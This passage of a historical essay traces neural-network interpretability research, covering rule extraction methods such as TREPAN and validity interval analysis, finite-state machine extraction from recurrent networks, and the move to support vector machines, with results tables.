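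Craven later criticized this approach, including his own earlier work. He argued that a network trained in a special way tends to learn different things from an ordinary one, so if the ordinary network is better at the task, describing the special one avoids the original problem. Thrun had similarly objected that most existing networks were not designed with rules in mind. Many researchers also believed that networks generalized well because of their distributed representations, so removing these to make extraction easier might make networks generalize less well, and good generalization was the reason for using them.

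This objection is strong but not decisive, because it depends on whether special training makes a network less accurate, which researchers could measure on each task. Craven and Shavlik's rules from networks trained with soft weight-sharing generalized better than rules from C4.5. But the objection does explain why decompositional methods were not widely used. They could describe networks trained for rule extraction, but most people who wanted an explanation already had a network trained in the ordinary way.

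### Proving rules about the whole network

Thrun tried to extract exactly correct rules while keeping distributed representations. His method, validity interval analysis, uses the hidden units only to work out which outputs are possible for a given range of inputs, without interpreting what each unit represents.

To test a rule, the method assumes the rule is wrong and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the rule is that the output turns on whenever the first input is above 0.8. The method restricts the first input to values between 0.8 and 1, lets the other inputs and the hidden units take any value between 0 and 1, and restricts the output to values that count as off. It then works forward through the network to calculate the smallest and largest total each unit could receive, and backward to remove hidden values that could not lead to an output in the allowed range. Both passes use linear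 programming, a technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under given limits. The ranges can only shrink, and if one becomes empty, no input satisfies the assumption, so the rule holds for every input it covers.

This is a much stronger guarantee than high fidelity on a test set. Stephen Gallant had earlier passed ranges through a network, but only forward. Thrun's method also passes them backward. Craven noted that this gives tighter ranges, so Thrun's method can confirm rules that Gallant's cannot.

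Thrun tested the method on a network of 13 units that had learned to calculate the position of a robot arm from the angles of its five joints. He wanted to find rules that separated safe combinations of angles from those that would make the arm hit the table. He started with a random combination of angles, treated it as a very narrow rule, and widened its ranges step by step for as long as the method could still prove the rule. Then he picked a combination that no rule covered and repeated the process.

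Some of the rules were impressive. One stated that the arm was safe if its second joint was at no more than 90.5 degrees and its third at no more than 27.3 degrees, whatever the other joints were doing. That rule alone covered 17.1 percent of all possible positions. The rest of the space was much harder to cover:

| Number of rules | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
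| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun also wrote that 11 rules were enough to cover more than half of the space, which does not fit these figures.)

The boundary between safe and unsafe positions was hard to describe with rules because it was curved, while each rule described a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each joint. Filling the space next to a curve takes ever smaller boxes, and Thrun pointed out that no finite number of them would fill it completely. He did not have to deal with 2^n combinations of inputs, and the network was tiny, yet he still ended up with 10,000 rules. Network size was therefore not the only obstacle, since even a small network can compute a function that has no short description in the chosen kind of rule.

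Thrun also acknowledged that linear programming was slow and that his method could fail to prove true rules because it analyzed each layer of weights separately. He doubted that any method could ever turn every network into a compact, accurate set of rules. "Neural networks are their own best description", he wrote, and rules might not suit complex ones. He still thought his method promising for deeper networks, because the small errors that approximate methods make at each layer add up.

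### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik went further in 1994 and stopped looking inside the network. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, they argued that rule extraction should be treated as a learning problem rather than a search problem. A program can learn rules from examples of a network's outputs, just as it can from any other data. Unlike ordinary learning programs, it can also query the network on as many new cases as needed.

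TREPAN, short for "trees parroting networks", applies this idea to decision trees. A decision tree classifies a case by asking a series of questions about it, where each answer determines the next question. Craven and Shavlik describe the algorithm roughly as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and replace their correct answers with the network's answers.
2. Start with a tree that has a single node containing all the examples, and put it in a queue.
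3. Take the most promising node from the queue. If fewer than 1,000 examples have reached it, make up new cases that would reach it, and get the network's answers for these too.
4. Find the yes-or-no question that best separates the classes at this node. Then try to improve it by adding conditions one at a time, to make an M-of-N question such as "are at least 2 of these 3 conditions true?"
5. Create a new node for each answer. If almost all the cases at a new node get the same answer from the network, leave it as an end point of the tree. Otherwise add it to the queue.
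6. Repeat from step 3 until the queue is empty or the tree has 15 questions.

An ordinary decision-tree program splits its data at every question, so it chooses the questions near the bottom of the tree from only a few examples. TREPAN avoids this problem by making up as many more cases as it needs. It makes up the value of each input separately, in proportion to how common that value is in the training data, so some cases may be combinations that never occur in reality.

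Most programs at the time finished one branch before starting on another. TREPAN instead works on whichever node offers the largest possible gain in fidelity, using this score for each node *n*:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 40 percent of cases and agrees with the network on 90 percent of them scores 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04. One that receives 10 percent of cases and agrees on half of them scores 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, so TREPAN would expand it first. The tree is therefore always a reasonable summary of the network for its size, and a user can stop growing it at any point.

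Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks. Two were predicting heart disease from 13 features of 303 patients and predicting the party of 435 members of Congress from 15 features of their voting records. The other two were recognizing promoters in a larger set of 468 examples with 57 features and recognizing protein-coding regions in a set of 20,000 DNA sequences with 64 features. The networks had one hidden layer with at most 40 units.

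| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in C4.5 tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

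(The numbers of questions are averages over several runs.)

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer questions, but that count somewhat understates their complexity, because an M-of-N question is harder to follow than a simple one. If each condition counts separately, TREPAN's promoter trees were about twice as large as C4.5's, and its heart and voting trees were slightly larger. Only its protein-coding trees were much smaller, with 36 conditions instead of 155.

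The promoter results also show that a tree can nearly match its network's accuracy without closely matching its predictions. The two differed by only 3 points in accuracy but disagreed on 14.3 percent of cases. Since there are only two classes, one of them must have been right whenever they disagreed, so the network alone was right on nearly 9 percent of all cases and the tree alone on nearly 6 percent. The tree therefore repeated fewer than half of the network's mistakes.

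TREPAN did scale in the sense that mattered to Craven and Shavlik, because adding hidden units makes each query a little slower but does not add rules. In his thesis, Craven also applied it to networks for predicting exchange rates and for controlling elevators, and to groups of networks that make decisions jointly. However, the four tasks above all had fewer than 70 inputs, each with a clear meaning, such as a vote or a DNA letter. A tree with 15 questions would be much less useful if the questions were about the brightness of single pixels in a photograph, because those questions would make little sense to a person.

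Craven and Shavlik saw it as an advantage that TREPAN could also describe other hard-to-read systems, such as programs that classify a case by finding similar past ones. TREPAN can do this because it ignores how a system reaches its answers. Two networks that give the same answers will therefore get the same or nearly the same tree, even if their hidden units work in completely different ways. A tree can show which conditions lead to a diagnosis, but not whether the network has a unit for age or handles old and young patients by the same steps.

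Whether this counts as interpreting the network depends on the purpose. A lender who has to justify decisions needs an accurate description of how the network treats each application, which a high-fidelity tree provides. TREPAN does not help someone studying hidden units as a theory of the mind. Arguably, it interprets the function the network has learned rather than the network itself. Researchers who took this approach could handle larger networks, but they gave up the question that had first led people to look at hidden units. Deep learning researchers later made the same tradeoff with surrogate models.

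### Hardness results

Golea's 1996 workshop paper *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network querying* suggests that some of these difficulties come from the problem itself rather than from poor methods. According to Zhou's summary in *Rule Extraction* (2004), Golea found that extracting rules is NP-hard in many cases, whether from a trained network or directly from the data. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, and nobody knows a method that solves such a problem quickly in all cases.

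Checking even a single rule extracted from a network can be very hard. One example starts with a logic puzzle made of many statements of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", where the aim is to make every statement true at once. A network can represent this puzzle with one hidden unit for each statement, which turns on if that statement is true, and an output unit that turns on only if all the hidden units are on. The rule "the output is always off" is then correct if and only if the puzzle has no solution, and deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is a standard example of an NP-hard problem. Researchers are still working on such checks, for example in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025).

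Results like Golea's concern the worst case, so they do not show that rule extraction was bound to fail. Trained networks may be easier than networks built from puzzles, and the results do not rule out approximate answers such as TREPAN's. The same hardness applies to learning rules straight from data, yet programs like C4.5 succeeded in practice because they look for a good tree rather than the best one. Worst-case hardness therefore cannot explain why people kept using decision trees but lost interest in extracting rules from networks.

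### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

Zhou also argued that two of the field's goals could conflict. Researchers wanted extracted rules to have both high fidelity, meaning agreement with the network, and high accuracy. When the network gets a case wrong, the rules cannot both match its answer and give the correct one. He called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, and said that nobody had recognized it before.

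The conflict had come up in his own research the year before, when he and two colleagues published an extraction method with two settings. One gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other gave high accuracy and moderate fidelity. They did not say which setting to prefer.

Zhou argued that the choice between fidelity and accuracy depends on the purpose. Researchers who extract rules *using* networks want an accurate, readable system and treat the network as a tool for getting one, so they should ignore fidelity. Researchers who extract rules *for* networks want to understand how a network works, so they should ignore accuracy. They should even worry if the rules are more accurate than the network, since such rules cannot be a true account of it. By this standard, Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules succeeded as an accurate, readable system but were less successful as an explanation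 of the network.

The dilemma is usually small because it arises only on cases that the network gets wrong. For a network that is right 95 percent of the time, it affects at most 5 percent of cases. On the rest, higher fidelity means higher accuracy. The dilemma can't explain why Thrun needed 10,000 rules, or why Alexander and Mozer's promoter rule was 6.6 points less accurate than the network.

Zhou's distinction between purposes is more useful than the dilemma. A network used only to get good rules has to compete with every other way of getting them. Zhou accepted this and wrote that people should use another learning method whenever it is more accurate for the problem. Much of the research on extraction therefore depended on networks staying more accurate than the alternatives.

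### What the researchers blamed

Some of the people who had built the field were disappointed with it by the end of the 1990s. Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote in *Rule Extraction* that after nearly a decade of active research, the technology had not had the impact it should have had. But they argued that getting readable descriptions from complex models was more important than ever, and that extraction could still succeed if researchers paid attention to several commonly overlooked issues.

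Craven had already argued in his thesis that most methods had one of two main weaknesses. They worked only on certain kinds of networks, or they could not cope with large ones. The most general methods tended to scale worst. Thrun's worked on almost any network but was slow and often produced rules that were too narrow, while Alexander and Mozer's was fast but assumed that each unit had a meaning of its own. Craven presented TREPAN as the solution to both problems, so he had an interest in describing its competitors this way. But a later doctoral thesis, *Rule extraction – the key to accurate and comprehensible data mining models*, covered a wider range of methods and also concluded that no existing algorithm was good enough on all of accuracy, comprehensibility, fidelity, scalability and generality.

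Diederich, Tickle and Geva (2010) made similar complaints a decade later in *Quo Vadis?*. They wrote that there had been significant applications, but that data-mining tools generally did not include rule extraction and a commercial breakthrough might still be some time away. Diederich and Tickle had helped write the 1995 classification, so they were unlikely to underrate the field. The three researchers blamed a lack of evaluation techniques and of larger benchmark data sets. They also saw promise in treating extraction as a process in which the user takes an active part.

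The experiments above support the complaint about benchmarks. Towell and Shavlik's promoter data had 106 examples, so getting a single example wrong changed the measured accuracy by almost a percentage point. The heart-disease data had 303 patients. Data sets this small can't reliably distinguish between methods that differ by a point or two, and they gave researchers little reason to test their methods on large networks. The complaint about evaluation is also fair, because none of these experiments tested whether people understood the rules.

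Rule extraction was probably also absent from data-mining tools because it took more work. To get a tree from TREPAN, users had to choose a network's size, train it, and then run a second program on it, while C4.5 produced a tree directly from the data. In Craven and Shavlik's results, the extra work improved accuracy by 10.8 points for heart disease, but by only 1.1 to 3.2 points on the other three tasks. For many users, that was probably not enough to justify a second program.

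## Why extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks stalled

Researchers who studied recurrent networks could check an extracted finite-state machine against the one used to produce the training data. The first extraction method, from 1991, could recover small machines correctly. New methods kept appearing until about 2004, but few handled larger networks or harder tasks, and the 1991 method remained the most widely used.

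### Hidden patterns as machine states

A recurrent network computes each new pattern of hidden activity from the current symbol and the previous pattern, much as a finite-state machine computes its next state from the current symbol and state. But the machine has a fixed list of states, while the network's hidden pattern can be any point in a continuous space with one dimension per hidden unit.

Most of the research used regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize, such as all strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row. One of the network's hidden units also serves as its output, and the network accepts a string if that unit is above 0.5 at the end of the string. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) justified choosing such tasks on the grounds that the tasks require a network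 to hold information for an unlimited time but not to find features in its input, so they mainly test the hidden state.

Clustering could show that hidden patterns fell into groups, but not which group followed which, as Elman pointed out about his own clusters. To extract a finite-state machine, researchers also had to record the transitions between groups.

### The Giles algorithm

The version that later researchers usually cited comes from Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*. It has five steps:

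1. Divide the range of each hidden unit, from 0 to 1, into *q* equal intervals. For *N* hidden units, this cuts the space of hidden patterns into q^N cells.
2. Find the cell that contains the network's starting pattern. This is the start state of the machine.
3. From that pattern, try every possible symbol and see which cell the network moves to. Record each move as a transition.
4. If a cell is new, make it a state, and try every symbol from the pattern that first reached it. If the search has already reached the cell, record the transition and go no further.
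5. When no new cells turn up, merge any states that give the same answers for every possible continuation of the string.

Omlin and Giles illustrated the method with two hidden units, three intervals and the language without three 0s in a row. Here is a similar example. There are 3 × 3 = 9 cells, and the search starts in cell A. Suppose it finds these transitions:

| Cell | Answer if the string ends here | Next cell after a 0 | Next cell after a 1 |
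|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Accept | B | A |
| B | Accept | C | D |
| C | Accept | E | D |
| D | Accept | B | A |
| E | Reject | E | F |
| F | Reject | E | F |

The search reached six of the nine cells. Cells A and D give the same output and lead to the same places, so they merge, and so do E and F. That leaves four states, one each for strings that so far end in no 0s, one 0, or two 0s, and one for strings that have already broken the rule. This is the smallest machine that recognizes the language.

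Giles, Miller and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They had a program generate a random ten-state machine and did not look at it. They trained four networks, with six or ten hidden units, on 1,000 strings labeled by the machine, and three learned the training set. When they extracted machines from different networks with different values of *q*, the same ten-state machine kept appearing. They guessed that it was the hidden machine, checked, and were right. The networks misclassified a few of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually under 1 percent, while the extracted machine misclassified none.

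The result depended on choosing a good value of *q*, because the other values mostly gave machines with more than 100 states. Omlin and Giles proposed starting at *q* = 2 and increasing it until the machine classified every training string correctly. They tested this rule on 125 networks with eight hidden units, trained on different numbers of strings from a ten-state machine. These are the average error rates on random strings of 1,000 symbols:

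| Training strings | Network | First machine to fit the training strings | Other machines that fit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With enough training data, the rule selected a machine that misclassified only 0.02 percent of strings, compared with 4.59 percent for the network. The network did worse because its small errors build up over a long string, while a machine returns to exactly the same state every time. The machine therefore describes what the network would have computed without the accumulated errors, and can't be a faithful description of the network itself.

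Researchers who wanted to find the language could also use other programs, which already learned finite-state machines directly from strings. Omlin and Giles admitted that recurrent networks might not be the best tool for learning regular languages. Similarly, C4.5 had been an alternative to TREPAN because it learned decision trees directly from data.

### The number of cells

Dividing each hidden unit's range into three intervals gives 27 cells for three hidden units, 59,049 for ten, and about 3.5 billion for 20. The search visits only the cells that the network reaches. Omlin and Giles found that the hidden patterns in a well-trained network cluster together, so the search ends long before it has visited every cell. However, nothing guarantees this for a large network, or for one that has learned its task badly. Giles and his coauthors called the question of scale "unresolved".

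A large set of symbols causes another problem. The search tries every symbol in every state, which is easy with 0s and 1s. If the symbols are English words, most combinations will never occur in a real sentence, and the extracted machine fills up with states that don't matter when people use the network.

### Clustering and sampling

Researchers dealt with the growth in cells by letting the hidden patterns determine the regions. In 1993 Zeng, Goodman and Smyth collected the patterns a network produced and grouped them with *k*-means, a standard method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. The number of regions then no longer depended on the number of hidden units. They still searched by trying every symbol from the center of each cluster.

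Other researchers replaced the search with sampling, running the network on real data and recording the transitions that occurred. In *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Jacobsson credits the first such method to Watrous and Kuhn's *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (1991). Sampling avoids impossible sentences but loses two of the search's guarantees.

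The first is determinism, which means that a state and a symbol always lead to the same next state. If one region in the earlier example covered both B and C, a 0 would sometimes lead from it to C, where the network accepts, and sometimes to E, where it rejects. Sampling records both transitions, so the result is no longer an ordinary finite-state machine. The Giles algorithm follows only the first pattern to reach each cell, so its machines are always deterministic, even when the network's behavior does not fit the cells.

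Sampling also doesn't guarantee a complete machine, one with a transition for every symbol in every state. If a symbol never follows a certain state in the data, the machine has no transition for it and can't continue when it appears there.

In 1998, Schellhammer and three colleagues dealt with both problems in a network that predicted words. When transitions conflicted, they kept the most common one, and they sent every missing transition to a special "rescue state". This barely reduced the machine's performance. That year, Tiňo and Vojtek kept all the conflicting transitions and gave each a probability, which preserves more information about the network. But their machines left out the network's outputs, so it was hard to judge how well the machines matched the network.

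Researchers also trained networks so that their hidden patterns would form tidy clusters. Das and Mozer assumed that the task needed a fixed set of states and that each hidden pattern was one of those states plus noise. Their network learned to remove the noise as it trained. This made extraction much easier but, as with specially trained feedforward networks, it did not help with networks trained in the ordinary way.

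Vahed and Omlin ran a network on every string up to a certain length and gave its outputs, but nothing about its hidden units, to a program that learns finite-state machines from examples. They reported that this recovered the correct machine more often than clustering did. The method is practical for short strings of 0s and 1s, but a 30-word vocabulary allows almost 22 billion sequences of seven words.

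### Kolen's objection

Every method that used hidden patterns assumed that dividing those patterns into a fixed set of states made sense. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that this assumption could produce illusory machines.

Kolen started from the definition of a state, under which two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Hidden patterns that are close together do not always meet this condition. Kolen specified a network with three recurrent units and started it from 1,000 points, all within 0.01 of a central point. By the seventh step, some points gave one output and some the other. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region in which the network moves. In such a network, dividing the space of hidden patterns into smaller cells only delays the problem, because the points in any cell eventually separate.

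Kolen also made an argument about the kind of machine a researcher would find. His example was a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. To recognize the runs from wheels of every speed, a machine has to check that their lengths match to within one, however long they are. A finite-state machine can't do this, because it can only count up to a fixed number. The task needs a more powerful machine, one that can handle a context-free language, such as correctly nested brackets.

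If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, each turn gives three runs of matching length. These runs form a context-sensitive language, which requires a still more powerful machine. The wheels have not changed, so the difference in apparent complexity comes entirely from how the observer divided the circle.

The wheel example does limited damage to the case for extraction. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs. The need for unlimited counting comes from pooling many wheels, whereas researchers extract a machine from one network at a time. Jacobsson also records a reply from Peter Tiňo, who had developed several extraction methods. Tiňo noted that the example divides time into steps as well as space into regions, although a recurrent network already runs in steps. The argument about nearby points is stronger, because it applies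 to a single network.

Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who wants a finite-state machine and will throw the network away afterwards. He objected to the claim that the machine explains the network. He thought researchers who wanted to understand recurrent networks should study them as dynamical systems, using the mathematics of how points move through a space over time.

### Casey's reply

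In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, Casey (1996) proved that the objection does not apply to a large class of networks. If a network carries out the computation of a finite-state machine robustly, meaning that small disturbances do not change the result, its hidden space must be organized like the smallest machine that can do that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, part of a survey by Forcada, describes this organization. Each state of the machine has its own region of hidden patterns, the regions do not overlap, and each has some width rather than being a single point. When the network reads a given symbol, every pattern in a region moves to the same next region.

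There are finitely many regions and each includes its boundary, so any two have a gap between them. Once the cells are smaller than the narrowest gap, no cell can contain patterns from two different states. Then it doesn't matter which pattern reaches a cell first, and the Giles algorithm recovers the right machine.

Casey also concluded that a network with noise in its hidden units can carry out only the algorithms of a finite-state machine. His first proof had a technical error, which he corrected in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). The result weakens Kolen's point about more powerful machines, since a network could reliably behave like one only if its hidden units were free of noise.

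However, Casey's theorem applies only to networks that already behave like a finite-state machine, and researchers usually do not know whether theirs does. To try to find out, Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, divided the hidden space into a fine grid, extracted the largest machine they could, and repeated this with a finer grid. The number of states should level off if the network is a finite-state machine and keep growing if it is not.

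They trained networks with two hidden units on seven simple regular languages that Masaru Tomita had introduced in 1982. These are the sizes of the machines they extracted once each network had learned its training strings:

| Tomita language | States in Tomita's machine | States extracted, 200 × 200 grid | States extracted, 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
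| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

Only the networks for languages 1 and 5 appeared to be finite-state machines at this point. With more training, the networks for languages 4 and 6 became machines with four and three states, respectively. In one pass through the training strings, the largest machine extracted from the network for language 4 shrank from 2,564 states to 4, although the network's weights moved by a total distance of only 0.004. The other three networks did not settle within 10,000 passes.

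Three of the seven networks learned all their training strings without becoming finite-state machines, although a machine with at most five states would have been enough. Tomita's training sets were small, and Blair and Pollack thought that fuller ones might have prevented this. But the result shows that Kolen's worry applied to trained networks as well as to those he constructed himself. Blair and Pollack's test was also impractical for bigger networks, because a grid this fine would have about 10^27 cells for ten hidden units.

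Jacobsson responded by lowering the goal. Any real task involves strings of limited length, so some finite-state machine can always describe what a network does on it. The useful question is then how closely a given machine approximates the network. This is reasonable, but it depends on measuring that closeness, called fidelity, and Jacobsson found no study that had measured it separately from accuracy.

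Kolen's objection was therefore partly right, but it probably did not stop the research. Most of the methods that Jacobsson reviewed appeared after 1993.

### Jacobsson's review of the field

Jacobsson's review is the best evidence on what went wrong, because it covers nearly every method published up to 2004. He was developing his own method, which gave him a reason to stress the faults of other methods, but readers can check most of his complaints against the papers.

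Most of the networks were small, and most of the tasks consisted of accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. Exceptions included work by Giles and others, who predicted exchange rates after converting them into a few symbols. Jacobsson wondered how many networks had only two or three hidden units because their designers wanted to plot the activity on a page. He gave no figures, and small networks were also enough for such simple tasks. If plotting was the reason, researchers were choosing networks to suit their tools, much as Towell and Shavlik built networks that suited their rules.

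The methods also had little connection with one another. Jacobsson counted eight ways of dividing up the hidden space and found no study that compared them. Only Vahed and Omlin had tested their method against a different kind of extraction. Almost all researchers cited the 1992 paper by Giles and his coauthors, but they often did not cite each other, and some seem to have arrived at similar ideas independently. The first algorithm was still the only one in wide use. Jacobsson wrote that later ones might be better, but that it was impossible to tell without comparisons.

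If extraction had really succeeded, he argued, researchers would have made it one of the first things they tried whenever they built a new kind of recurrent network. Part of the problem may have been a shortage of networks worth explaining. In theory a recurrent network can compute anything a digital computer can, but in 1994 Bengio, Simard and Frasconi had shown that training one to remember information over long sequences was very difficult. A network that has learned a four-state language needs little explanation, since the person who trained it usually knows the four states already.

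Jacobsson recommended, as Craven and Shavlik had in 1999, that researchers write general methods, share their software and work with people who already had networks to explain. He also wanted a way to divide the hidden space by what the patterns do instead of how close together they are.

### CrySSMEx

He published such a method, CrySSMEx, the following year in *The crystallizing substochastic sequential machine extractor* (Jacobsson, 2006). CrySSMEx starts with a single-state machine and a record of a network's hidden patterns, inputs and outputs. It then looks for ambiguous states, meaning those whose patterns give different outputs or lead to different next states after the same symbol. It splits those states, merges any states that appear to behave identically, and repeats until no state is ambiguous.

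This addresses several of the complaints in the review. The user doesn't have to choose *q* or a number of clusters. Patterns can be grouped or separated by how they behave, regardless of the distance between them. The intermediate machines are probabilistic, so a user can stop early and still have a rough description. Jacobsson reported results for a network with about 1,000 hidden units, for chaotic systems, and for a network trained on a language that no finite-state machine can fully capture. However, the cycle may never end for a chaotic network.

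The method recovers determinism but not completeness, because it relies on sampled data and can't describe what a network does with a symbol that never occurred in a given state. These gaps also make merging states risky, since two states may look identical only because the data included no input that would distinguish them.

A larger trial followed in 2007, when *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, applied a variant to a network that predicted the next word in sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The network had a 30-word vocabulary and a recurrent layer of 1,000 units. After one round of splitting, the machine had five states, each standing for a kind of word that the network expected next. It showed how the network could handle one clause inside another. But it did not track whether the noun was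 singular or plural, so after "that" it chose between a singular and a plural verb with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The network always got this right. The next machine, with seven states, was more detailed but already harder to read.

This was far beyond the strings of 0s and 1s in most earlier work. However, the connections into and within the 1,000-unit layer were random, and training changed only the layers after it. The trial therefore shows that CrySSMEx could handle a large hidden space, but it is weaker evidence that the method could describe a large recurrent layer that had itself been trained.

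CrySSMEx does not seem to have spread much beyond its inventor, who was also the first author of the 2007 paper. Interest in extraction revived after 2017. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which Giles coauthored, returned to the type of network he had used in 1991. *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) presented a new algorithm based on methods for learning a machine by asking questions about it, which computer scientists had been developing since the 1980s.

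## The move to support vector machines, which have no learned hidden layer

In the late 1990s many machine-learning researchers switched from neural networks to support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM classifies a new case by comparing it with selected training examples, using a similarity measure its designer chose beforehand. Training an SVM does not create hidden units, so researchers who switched had none to interpret. But users found SVMs just as hard to follow as networks, and some researchers who had extracted rules from networks began extracting them from SVMs.

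### How an SVM reaches its answer

Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended earlier work to training data that no boundary can separate perfectly. Their SVM sorts cases into two classes with this decision function:

f(x) = sign(Σ_i a_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b)

Here *x* is the new case, *x_i* is a training example, and *y_i* is that example's label, either +1 or −1. The function *K*, called the kernel, measures how similar two cases are. The weight *a_i* sets how much the example counts, and *b* is a constant, like the bias of a unit in a network. If the total is above zero, the machine assigns the new case to the positive class.

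Suppose each case has two inputs, *p* and *q*, and there are only two training examples: a positive one at (1, 1) and a negative one at (1, −1). The designer chooses a kernel that multiplies the matching inputs of two cases, adds the results and squares the total. Training then gives each example a weight of ¼ and sets *b* to zero. For a new case at (−2, −1), the calculation is:

- Similarity to the positive example: (−2 × 1 + −1 × 1)² = 9
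- Similarity to the negative example: (−2 × 1 + −1 × −1)² = 1
- Total: ¼ × 9 − ¼ × 1 = 2, so the case is positive

For any new case, the total is *p* × *q*, so this SVM outputs "positive" whenever the two inputs have the same sign. A single unit that adds up weighted inputs can't compute this, and a network needs hidden units to do it. The SVM can compute it without them because squaring has the same effect as supplying the ready-made features *p*², *q*², and a multiple of *p* × *q*. Training only had to put all the weight on the last one.

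If the designer leaves out the squaring, the same two examples produce a different classifier. Its total is *q*, so it classifies the case at (−2, −1) as negative. The kernel no longer supplies the product of the inputs as a feature, and training can't add it. A network trained by backpropagation can learn such a feature in its hidden units.

Training an SVM assigns a weight to each training example. Cortes and Vapnik's method finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, with a penalty for examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side of it. Only those examples and the ones exactly on the edge of the gap get a weight above zero. They are called support vectors, and the other examples don't affect how the trained SVM classifies new data.

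The kernel also greatly reduces computation, because the SVM never calculates the features themselves. In one experiment on 256-pixel images of digits, Cortes and Vapnik used a kernel equivalent to about 10^16 features. The SVM needed an average of only 190 support vectors for each digit class.

Cortes and Vapnik pointed out that an SVM's decision function can be drawn as a two-layer network in which each middle unit measures how similar the new case is to one support vector, which is a training example. The role of every middle unit is therefore known in advance, much as in the old perceptrons, whose designers also fixed the middle units. Hinton later described SVMs as perceptrons with a clever way of choosing the final weights, and stressed that they could not learn several layers of features.

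Someone who wanted to know what an SVM had learned could still look at its support vectors. Burges and Schölkopf noted in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines* (NIPS 1996) that retraining an SVM on its support vectors alone gives the same solution. Different kernels also tend to select the same examples, so the support vectors show something about the data as well as the machine. But they make a poor explanation because they lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, so they are mostly borderline cases rather than typical ones. There can also be too many to examine easily. On a larger set of digits, Cortes and Vapnik's SVM had between 989 and 2,765 support vectors for each digit.

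### Theory and repeatable training

SVMs came with an explanation of why they should work on new cases. Cortes and Vapnik cited a result that if an SVM separates its training data without errors, its expected error rate on new cases is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. With 190 support vectors and 7,300 training images, for example, this ratio is about 2.6 percent.

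The result strictly applies to averages over many training sets, while Cortes and Vapnik used the number of support vectors from just one. Even so, the limit held in all their experiments. It never exceeded 3 percent, and the actual error of a classifier for a single digit never exceeded 1.5 percent. The formula does not include the number of features, which helps explain why using a kernel with 10^16 of them did not hurt accuracy.

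Researchers had no comparable explanation for large neural networks, which often worked well even when they seemed to have too many adjustable weights for the available data. In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet Vapnik that by 2000 people would understand theoretically why such networks worked. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using the networks. Hinton, who later told the story, pointed out that both predictions were wrong.

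Training an SVM was also more predictable than training a neural network. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, a summary by LeCun, Bengio, Cortes, Vapnik and colleagues, describes network training as a non-convex problem and SVM training as a convex one. In a non-convex problem, the error can have many separate low points. Backpropagation starts from random weights, so two runs can end at different low points and produce different networks. A convex problem has no low points worse than the best one, and Cortes and Vapnik showed that the SVM's decision function is unique. Anyone who uses the same data and settings should therefore get the same classifier.

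This difference also matters for interpretation, because a description of one trained network may not fit the network from another run. Hinton's family-tree network, for example, did better on new facts in one run than in another. SVMs avoid this problem, but the user still has to choose a kernel and a penalty for errors, and different choices can give different answers.

People who just wanted a working classifier may have preferred SVMs mainly because training them took less skill. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that research on networks had slowed because people thought the best results required "arcane black magic". The three researchers disagreed and gave simple instructions for training a network well.

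### Accuracy on handwritten digits

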